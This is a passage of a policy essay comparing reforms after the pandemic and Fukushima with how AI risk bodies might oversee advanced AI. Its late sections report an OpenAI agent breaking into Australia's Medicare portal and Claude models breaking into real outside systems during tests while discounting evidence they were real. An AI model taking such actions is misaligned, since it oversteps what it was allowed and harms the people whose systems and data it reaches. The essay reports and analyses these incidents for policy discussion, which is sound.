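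UKHSA had a poor start. In October 2021, its first month of full operation, it suspended a private laboratory in Wolverhampton that had wrongly told about 39,000 people they did not have COVID-19. Test and Trace had hired the laboratory, so UKHSA inherited the problem. *UKHSA condemned by MPs for 'staggering' financial failings* (Owen, 2023) reported that the agency also inherited £3.3 billion of stock that it could not properly account for. MPs found UKHSA's financial controls so weak that it could not produce accounts fit for audit in its first year.

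UKHSA has not yet faced another pandemic, so nobody knows whether it would expand testing faster than PHE did. In November 2026 Heather Hallett published the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026). She concluded that a lack of coordinated laboratory capacity had led to the halt in community testing, according to Hits Radio's account, *UK Covid Inquiry* (2026). The fault therefore lay partly in poor coordination between laboratories, which no single agency controlled. Her nine recommendations include a UK-wide system for testing, tracing and isolation, with reliable financial support for people who have to stay at home.

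The association of local public-health directors welcomed this but asked for clearly defined local roles and infection data down to postcode level (ADPH, 2026). Directors had made similar complaints in 2020, when Test and Trace gave large contracts to private companies and bypassed local government. Six years after the abolition, Britain was still discussing how to connect its laboratories and share data with local officials.

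### Japan after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three of its reactors melted down. More than 150,000 people left their homes. Parliament created an independent commission with the power to demand documents, led by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a doctor and former president of the Science Council of Japan. In July 2012 the commission called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO).

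The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the industry ministry, which promoted nuclear power. Its officials moved between safety and promotion posts, and some senior ministry officials later took jobs with the power companies. TEPCO often knew more than the officials who were supposed to check its work. Kurokawa's commission found that both the agency and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. The agency knew that TEPCO had not prepared for this but did not order it to. A few months after the accident, it came to light that officials had also asked power companies to send employees to public meetings to speak in favour of nuclear projects.

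In September 2012 the government replaced the agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority. The prime minister appoints the five commissioners who run it, with parliament's consent, and cannot freely dismiss them. The government had first proposed a less independent body under the environment ministry, but opposition parties pressed for a commission. Unlike its predecessor, the authority can make existing reactors meet new safety standards. Most of its first staff came from the old agency, but a new rule was meant to stop them from returning to ministries that promoted nuclear power.

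The authority has repeatedly refused the industry's requests, which the old regulator rarely did. In 2019 it declined to extend a deadline for building back-up control facilities against terrorist attacks, and Kyushu Electric had to shut two reactors the following year. In 2021 it barred TEPCO from restarting its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant because of security failures, and kept the ban for more than two years. In November 2024 it rejected a reactor for the first time, at Tsuruga, because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. By the end of 2025, only 14 of the 54 reactors in place before the accident had restarted.

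Refusals do not prove that a regulator is making good decisions, since a cautious one can keep safe reactors closed and raise the price of electricity. But the authority had specific geological reasons for its Tsuruga decision, and the operator had altered records of the rock samples it submitted. In January 2026 the authority also suspended its review of the Hamaoka plant after another company admitted that it might have chosen earthquake data improperly. An outsider had tipped off the authority. The episode shows that even a stricter regulator depends heavily on information from the companies it regulates.

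Its independence has come under strain too. By 2022 former industry ministry officials held the top posts in its secretariat. That December a citizens' group revealed that staff had privately discussed extending reactors' operating lives with the industry ministry before the commissioners took up the subject. The commissioners approved the necessary rule changes in February 2023 by four to one. The dissenter, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, said the change was not based on new scientific findings and did not improve safety. Such open dissent at least lets outsiders see when experts disagree, which SAGE's agreed minutes did not.

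The evidence on public trust is mixed. Judges in several district courts have halted reactors that the authority had approved, though higher courts overturned most of these orders. In a February 2023 poll by the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun*, 51 per cent of respondents favoured restarting reactors and 42 per cent opposed it, the first majority in favour since the accident. The authority's record may have contributed, but energy prices had also risen sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine. The poll question also did not directly measure trust in the regulator, since someone can distrust it and still want cheaper electricity.

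The authority has not faced another accident like Fukushima. An earthquake on the Noto peninsula on 1 January 2024 damaged transformers at the Shika plant, whose reactors had been shut since 2011, without causing a serious release of radiation. It also blocked roads and destroyed houses that people would have needed in a nuclear emergency. Local governments write the evacuation plans, and the authority does not have to approve them before a reactor starts.

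### Australia's new disease centre

Australia was the only member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, without a national disease agency when the pandemic began. Public-health specialists had asked for one since 1987, but conservative governments resisted, arguing that it would duplicate existing work. The opposition health spokeswoman, Anne Ruston, later added that Australia had handled the pandemic better than some countries that had one. The low number of Australian deaths in 2020 gives her argument some support.

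The Labor government elected in 2022 had promised to create a centre, and in September 2023 it also announced an independent review of the pandemic response by a former senior civil servant, an epidemiologist and a health economist. They reported in October 2024 that trust had eroded and that Australians were unlikely to accept many of the same measures again. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *COVID-19 Response Inquiry Summary Report* adds that many of the health professionals, officials and political leaders who had managed the response were no longer in their posts. The reviewers saw this as a danger for the next crisis. Most of these people had left because they were exhausted or had moved on, not because they were dismissed.

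AusDoc's *Trust in science and government eroded by pandemic response* reports that reviewers of the pandemic response in Australia advised governments to share more of the evidence and advice behind major decisions. The reviewers also estimated that delays in the vaccine programme cost A$31 billion, according to Reuters' *Fewer Australians will accept lockdowns in future pandemics, report says* (2024). The government had excluded decisions that states took on their own from the review, although states had imposed most of the lockdowns, school closures and internal border closures. The reviewers could therefore describe the loss of trust but not fully examine some of its most likely causes.

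The Australian Centre for Disease Control became a separate body on 1 January 2026, after two years as an interim unit in the health department. Under the 2025 Act, its director-general gives public-health advice independently of ministers. The director-general must also publish that advice and the analysis behind it, with limited exceptions such as threats to national security or harm to individuals (Australian CDC, *Legislation and transparency*). The centre can order people and organisations to hand over health information, and must list these orders publicly. It also reports every year on the country's pandemic preparedness, so a decline like the one in Canada's warning network should be easier to notice, provided the centre is willing to report its own weaknesses.

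The health minister still appoints the director-general of the Australian Centre for Disease Control. The Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 19, 2025-26* (2025) notes that the minister must be satisfied of the candidate's expertise, but the Australian Medical Association wanted a firmer guarantee that appointments would not be political. The director-general also chairs their own advisory council, an arrangement that the Public Health Association of Australia opposed. In *Amendments to the Australian Centre for Disease Control Bill*, Sophie Scamps, an independent MP and doctor, cited Kennedy's influence over the American CDC as a reason to make appointments independent of government. The law leaves a gap, because the minister cannot dictate the advice but can still appoint a director-general likely to agree with him.

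The duty to publish could also repeat the imbalance Hallett found in Britain, where scientific advice was much more public than economic advice. The Australian law covers the centre's own public health advice, so in the next emergency citizens may again see the case for restrictions in more detail than estimates of their cost.

The centre's funding and political support are also uncertain. The government promised A$251.7 million over the four years from 2024–25 and A$73.3 million a year from 2028–29. The Public Health Association thought the centre would need hundreds of millions a year and asked how much of the money was new. An independent review in 2028 will consider whether to extend the centre's work to chronic disease. A future conservative government could have little attachment to the centre, which its parties opposed for years.

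### What the five cases have in common, and the limits of comparing them

| Case | Who did the repair | People | Structure and new powers | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea after MERS (2015) | Government, after a critical state audit | Minister and agency head replaced; Jeong punished, kept and later promoted | Same agency, higher rank; emergency approval of tests, access to phone and card records | COVID-19: very fast testing and few deaths in 2020, many more in 2022 |
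| Canada after SARS (2003) | Government, on the advice of outside experts | Mostly existing staff under a new chief public health officer | New agency with its own law; weak hold over provincial data | COVID-19: no early-warning alert, risk rated low until mid-March 2020 |
| England (2020) | The health secretary in office during the failure | Most staff transferred; new chief executive | Agency split and merged; no new law | No comparable pandemic; poor accounts and an inherited laboratory failure |
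| Japan after Fukushima (2011) | Parliament and government, with an independent investigation | New commissioners, mostly old staff | Independent commission; power to impose new standards on old reactors | No comparable accident; refused several industry requests |
| Australia (2026) | Government, partly on the advice of outside reviewers | Many experienced people had already left | New centre; independent advice, duty to publish, power to demand data | None yet |

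South Korea and Japan gave officials specific powers to correct faults that had already caused harm, while England changed the organisation first and investigated later. That difference is a plausible reason why the South Korean and Japanese reforms look better. None of the five governments handed the repair mainly to outside critics, whereas the United States did in 2025. Canada's case shows, however, that outside investigation does not guarantee a good result.

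Five cases are too few to show which feature of a reform mattered. Suppose countries differ in five yes-or-no ways: whether outsiders investigated first, whether leaders left, whether the agency gained legal powers, whether the next test came soon, and whether the central government controlled the response. These answers have 32 possible combinations, and five cases cover at most five of them. South Korea and Canada differ in several of these ways. South Korea faced COVID-19 less than five years after MERS, when many of the same people were still at work. Canada faced it almost 17 years after SARS, by which time more could have been forgotten. Canada's agency might have looked excellent if it had been tested in 2008.

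A different selection of cases could also give a different impression. Governments write more about reforms that succeeded, and journalists write more about conspicuous failures, so little-noticed successes and mediocre results are missing. The agencies also face different threats. A nuclear regulator can refuse a licence and wait for better evidence, but a health agency facing a new virus has to act within days. Polls in the five countries don't measure trust in the same way, so the comparison is better evidence of how the agencies performed than of whether people came to rely on the reformed ones.

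Nobody can observe what would have happened under different decisions. If Jeong had resigned in 2016, her successor might have ordered the same test kits on the same day, since the law and the manufacturers would still have been in place. PHE might have learned from its mistakes if Hancock had kept it, or it might have continued to turn away university laboratories. Researchers could reduce this uncertainty by tracing tasks such as approving a test or sending an alert, and checking who made each decision and under what rule. For Canada's missing alert, that would mean asking the analysts why they did not propose one.

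## Reasoning by analogy: what COVID-19 suggests for AI risk bodies

Governments are deciding who should oversee advanced artificial intelligence while people still argue about who failed in the pandemic. AI risk bodies are public or independent organisations that evaluate, regulate or investigate advanced AI systems. Most are new or exist only in draft laws, so they have little record and people reason from older institutions instead. Several writers have used the pandemic to predict how AI oversight will go.

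### Learning from smaller failures

Many people who worry about AI hope that trouble will come gradually. If weaker systems do limited harm first, governments will have time to learn before anyone builds a system that could do irreversible damage. The AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna questioned this hope in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020). "Slow takeoff" here means that world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Krakovna thought this pace would let institutions learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree in time that they had a serious problem.

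She argued that institutions had the same chances before COVID-19 and mostly wasted them. Lessons from SARS did not carry over to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Western governments had at least a month's warning from China, but most did not use it to buy protective equipment or build up testing. As late as March 2020, many people dismissed the virus as no worse than flu. She concluded that a slow AI takeoff might not be much safer than a sudden leap unless institutions improved first.

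South Korea is a counterexample, since its reforms after MERS sped up testing in 2020. Institutions can learn from a smaller failure, at least if it happened at home and the next threat is similar. The second condition is harder to meet for AI. Krakovna expected more general systems to differ from earlier ones in ways that would make old remedies hard to reuse. A later commenter on her essay found some hope in governments' faster reaction to the Omicron variant, but only for dangers similar to those they had already faced.

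AI researchers who discussed the essay also doubted the comparison. Some said that developers can decline to release a dangerous system, whereas nobody can stop every new virus from appearing, so the pandemic tested emergency response more than prevention. Others expected the causes of AI misbehaviour to stay much the same as systems became more capable, which would let researchers study them early. The first objection depends on companies holding back a dangerous system, and competition gives them a reason to release it.

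### Whether a warning event would change policy

In 2022 Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation in California, drew the harsher lesson that even an AI accident that frightened everyone would probably not produce a competent response. His evidence was that governments had not banned gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, after a pandemic that killed millions and cost trillions of dollars. By his account, only a few researchers wanted to do this work, often with public money, so stopping it should have been easy. Soares reasoned that governments that had failed to do so would also fail to respond well to AI, where companies have far more money behind them.

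Critics replied that COVID-19 is only one case. Governments reacted strongly to the attacks of 11 September 2001, fixed the Y2K computer-date problem before it did much harm, and paid to secure former Soviet nuclear weapons. Some failures also had ordinary political causes. Congress dropped about $30 billion for pandemic preparedness from a larger bill, apparently because few voters were pressing for the money. Soares's defenders answered that controlling AI is harder than achieving any of those past successes, so governments would have to do better than they ever have.

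His main example has since weakened. In May 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to suspend funding for the most dangerous gain-of-function research. The order was a response to the warning, but it took five years and covered only one country. Not everyone agrees that the pandemic was a warning about laboratories, since the origin of the virus is still disputed.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the think tank Chatham House, examines when a crisis leads to reform by comparing COVID-19 with the financial crisis of 2007–08 and the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017. It argues that the financial crisis produced lasting rules because it hit all the major economies at once, experts understood how it spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had the necessary powers. COVID-19 was large enough to prompt co-operation,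 but governments blamed one another, expertise became political and the WHO could not enforce anything.

The same could easily happen after an AI accident. The 2008 example is also awkward because the central banks and regulators that led the repair had themselves failed to prevent the crash. Chatham House also notes that poorer countries had little influence over the new rules.

### Experts, trade-offs and overreach

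The economist Tyler Cowen was more concerned with which experts people listen to. His May 2023 Bloomberg column, *AI Experts Aren’t Always Right About AI*, begins with the pandemic, when public-health experts trained to put safety first often dominated the discussion. He feared that people would repeat the mistake by deferring to AI scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to warn about the technology. In the full text, reprinted by the Star Tribune, Cowen accepts that Hinton understands neural networks but doubts that this qualifies him to predict unemployment or how AI systems might keep one another in check. Cowen wanted a systematic cost-benefit analysis that included the illnesses AI might cure and the risks of pausing while rivals continued.

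Hallett's finding that British ministers received little economic modelling supports Cowen's general point. But Cowen also concludes that the best way to make AI safe is to build it and deal with problems along the way. He acknowledges that this rests on his prior beliefs, such as that decentralised societies are fairly robust, and an economist has no special authority on that question either. His approach also works only if people notice problems in time to fix them. An earlier Econlib post, *Ryan Bourne's Ironic Mention of Tyler Cowen*, complained that Cowen himself relied on narrow experts during the pandemic.

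Roger Bate, who writes on health policy, argues in *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* (2026) that governments met an uncertain threat with extreme measures, treated dissent as a moral failing and rarely admitted error. He sees an "oversight paradox" in AI policy. Anyone who wants to slow AI down needs governments to do it, but he thinks their recent conduct makes them the institutions we can least trust to use such power with restraint. Private firms at least face liability, competition and damage to their reputations.

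Some of this fits the pandemic record, including Francis Collins's reaction to the Great Barrington Declaration. But most Western governments dropped their remaining restrictions during 2022, although Bate claims that authorities seldom give up emergency powers willingly. He is a critic with his own position, and the Brownstone Institute, which published the essay, has campaigned against lockdowns since it was founded.

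Bate's inference from public health agencies to AI risk bodies is also loose. The CDC would not regulate AI, and too much power did not cause its test kit to fail. Competition can make private firms more secretive, which weakens one of the restraints he relies on.

### LessWrong's record on the pandemic

Some people who warn about AI cite their community's early alarm about COVID-19 as a reason to believe them. Many of them write on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and AI. Goldman thought track records might be a layperson's best evidence of which experts to trust, so the claim is worth checking.

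*Has LessWrong been a good early alarm bell for the pandemic?*, a post by a member of the forum, counted six posts about the pandemic up to 20 February 2020, which it took as the start of the stock-market crash. Posting did not accelerate until about a week later. Other members objected that the market had not really fallen until 24 February, that the number of posts was a poor measure, and that many people had been preparing in private. A hospital worker in Australia wrote that the forum had consistently been two or three days ahead of hospital managers.

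A critique published in 2026 compared LessWrong's early response to COVID-19 with that of the wider public. In late January 2020, 37 per cent of Americans said in a poll that they were very concerned about the virus spreading in the United States. On 2 February, *The New York Times* reported that many leading specialists thought a pandemic was likely. On 25 February, San Francisco declared an emergency and the CDC warned Americans that disruption to everyday life might be severe. LessWrong's most prominent post telling people to prepare appeared three days later.

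Defenders of the forum accused the critic of selecting evidence. They pointed to a late-January post on a related forum that estimated an over 2 per cent chance of more than 50 million deaths within a year. They also noted that Dominic Cummings had credited this community with convincing him that Britain needed to change its policy. But his account is mainly evidence of what he was reading, and specialists had been early too. Imperial College estimated on 25 January that each infected person was infecting 2.6 others, according to *experts shmexperts* (2020), a comparison of what experts and commentators were saying at the time.

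LessWrong therefore seems to have been about as early on COVID-19 as a good newspaper, and earlier than some officials. That is a respectable record, but it doesn't give the site's members any special authority on AI. A virus that is already spreading is also much easier to forecast than machines that nobody has built yet.

### How far the analogy holds

Feedback on decisions about AI can be as quick as it was on the CDC's test kit, or even slower than it was on school closures. A company can often learn what an AI system did by checking its logs. It may not learn whether its training has made the system safe in unfamiliar situations until the system encounters one. If the worst fears about AI came true, nobody would be able to act on what was learned. Successful prevention would be as hard to notice as the disaster preparedness that American voters failed to reward. Slow feedback would also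 tempt a regulator to pander.

COVID-19 and AI are more alike in the plans made beforehand. Governments entered 2020 with plans written for influenza, while many AI plans are policies that companies wrote for themselves. These policies usually set thresholds at which a company must assess a danger more closely or add protections. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* argues that people in the field have concentrated on prevention and lack a serious plan for when it fails.

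A threshold also depends on who measures it. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in a public report on the risks of its systems that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a California non-profit that tests advanced AI, also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic called it plausible that the speed-up had passed a factor of 2, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

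METR later estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores were growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). If Anthropic's own estimate of 1.97 was similarly uncertain, there was roughly a 45 per cent chance that the true value exceeded 2. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, which would reduce that chance somewhat. Even so, a reader of the public report could not have known how close the company was to 2.

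In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the report had understated how much AI was accelerating progress. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. Canada's public health agency made a mistake comparable to the report's understatement when it rated the risk from COVID-19 as low in early 2020.

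The analogy is weakest on who holds the expertise. In 2020 the scientists at the CDC and on SAGE worked for or advised governments, and an auditor or judge could demand their records. The people who know most about advanced AI work for the companies that build it. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, a RAND report by Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), describes simulated crises in which governments depended on what the developer chose to tell them and international negotiations moved too slowly to help. Before the Fukushima accident, Japan's nuclear regulator similarly depended on the power company TEPCO for information.

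Conflicts of interest are also stronger in AI. Health officials in 2020 had reputations to protect, but an AI company sells the product whose safety it is assessing. Critics have a stake too. People who have predicted disaster for years would like an investigation to prove them right, and so would people who have long called the danger exaggerated.

Americans are less divided by party over AI than over COVID-19. In Pew Research Center surveys from 2025, about half of each party's supporters were more concerned than excited about AI. But the CDC once had broad support in both parties, and support for a new AI regulator whose head answers to the president could split along party lines in the same way.

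### Who investigates AI failures now

On 19 June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into a data portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself. This one was for internal use, lacked the usual safeguards of public models and had instructions to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to show how long news of the breach took to spread.

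| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the responsible agency, see the email | 84 |
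| 15 September | The agency confirms the security flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute have been told | 92 |
| 24 September | Australians learn of the breach | 97 |

OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 97 days. It apparently did not notice the breach for the first 54 days, and found it only in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. For the next 29 days it knew but did not tell the Australian government. The government took the remaining two weeks, partly because nobody read the inbox on the first day and its offices were slow to pass the news to each other.

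The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026). He also said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). OpenAI had told the agency much the same. Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026) reported that three other government systems might also have been compromised.

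The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. This is faster than we would expect from Soares's argument, though Australia took more than three years to turn its promise of a disease centre into a permanent agency.

Anthropic investigated its own incidents. Between 30 July and 9 September, it disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. UK government testers separately reported another incident.

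This was more specific than the CDC's review of itself. But Anthropic also decided how to classify its own model's behaviour, and a reckless model needs different remedies from a deceptive one. Dekker's question about who gets to draw the line therefore applies here.

METR comes closest to being an outside investigator. From August to October 2026, a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and conducted about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

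Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted what the report calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a sensible reason if faster progress is dangerous, but withholding the information also helps Anthropic against its competitors. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. The public therefore knows roughly what is missing, but still has to trust METR as it once had to trust the CDC's laboratories.

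An evaluator that works by invitation has a motive to stay on good terms with its host, but METR does not seem to have given in to it. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR said that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic later gave METR more access. For an October review of another part of the August report, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) accepted terms that let the company veto publication, though it made no redactions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could itself have ordered an outside review of the August report but had not done so when Zvi Mowshowitz discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

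A company's staff may see a problem first. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information and said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he had been told the problem was how he communicated with it.

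Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the messages. If other employees believe the researchers lost their jobs for talking to an evaluator, they will say less to the next one, even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals.

Public authorities have begun to claim a larger role. By 4 December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which is law. The newsletter Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI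 companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

A regulator inside the Commerce Department could face the same conflict as Japan's old nuclear regulator, because the department exists largely to promote American business.

Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Some lawyers think an exemption for research puts the companies' internal tests beyond the law's reach. If so, the Commission could lack authority over the tests in which agents got out.

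### Design options and their drawbacks

A permanent investigator, separate from AI companies and their regulator, would have no earlier decisions to defend. The aviation model of no-blame investigation may suit AI agents better than it suits pandemics, because the log of an agent's actions resembles a flight recorder. Companies would have to keep these logs and hand them over on demand. But the people best able to read them mostly work for the companies or might want to work for them. Withholding blame is also harder to justify for a rich company than for a pilot who reports her own mistake.

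Prompt disclosure would address the clearest failure in the Medicare case. If OpenAI had been required to notify the affected government within three days of recording the breach, Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The rule would not have shortened the 54 days before that, and it could make matters worse by rewarding companies that never review their agents' old runs and so have nothing to report. Disclosure rules therefore need to include a duty to search for breaches, and some delay before publication so that a system's owner can fix the flaw before other attackers learn of it.

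Governments could also require regulators to publish the advice they give ministers, as Australia's new disease centre must. But advice about AI will often contain details that would help a rival or an attacker, so officials would have a plausible excuse to withhold anything that embarrassed them. A partial remedy, modelled on METR's list of redactions, would be for the regulator to publish its conclusions and describe what it has left out. Even then, advisers who expect their written advice to be published may give their frankest views by phone instead.

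Fixed terms would make it harder for a president or minister to dismiss an official for an unwelcome finding. They also need legal protection, since staggered terms did not protect the CDC's vaccine advisers from Kennedy. But fixed terms would protect poor officials too. AI changes within months, so someone appointed for her knowledge of today's systems may be out of date halfway through a five-year term, and Bate would reasonably ask who could then remove her.

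Reviewers with no stake in the earlier dispute are valuable because both sides can accept their corrections. Britain's statistics regulator had no such stake when it questioned the estimate of 23,000 deaths, but most AI specialists have one. Researchers move between companies, evaluators and campaign groups, and many have publicly said how dangerous they think the technology is. A panel chosen for neutrality might not understand the evidence. Statisticians, accident investigators and auditors could lead the review and question specialists from both camps as witnesses, but they would need time to learn the subject, and companies might release several new models in the meantime.

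Governments could agree on rules before a crisis, while nobody yet knows whom the rules will hurt. Chatham House recommends setting up channels between technical experts in different countries in advance, and Shamir and colleagues want international arrangements that can start quickly. But advance plans were not enough in 2020. Rules about procedure are more likely to remain useful in an unexpected crisis than rules about a particular danger. They can settle who takes charge, who must hand over data, who estimates the costs and when emergency powers expire. A government may still ignore them in an emergency, and they may be unenforceable against a company whose main computers are abroad.
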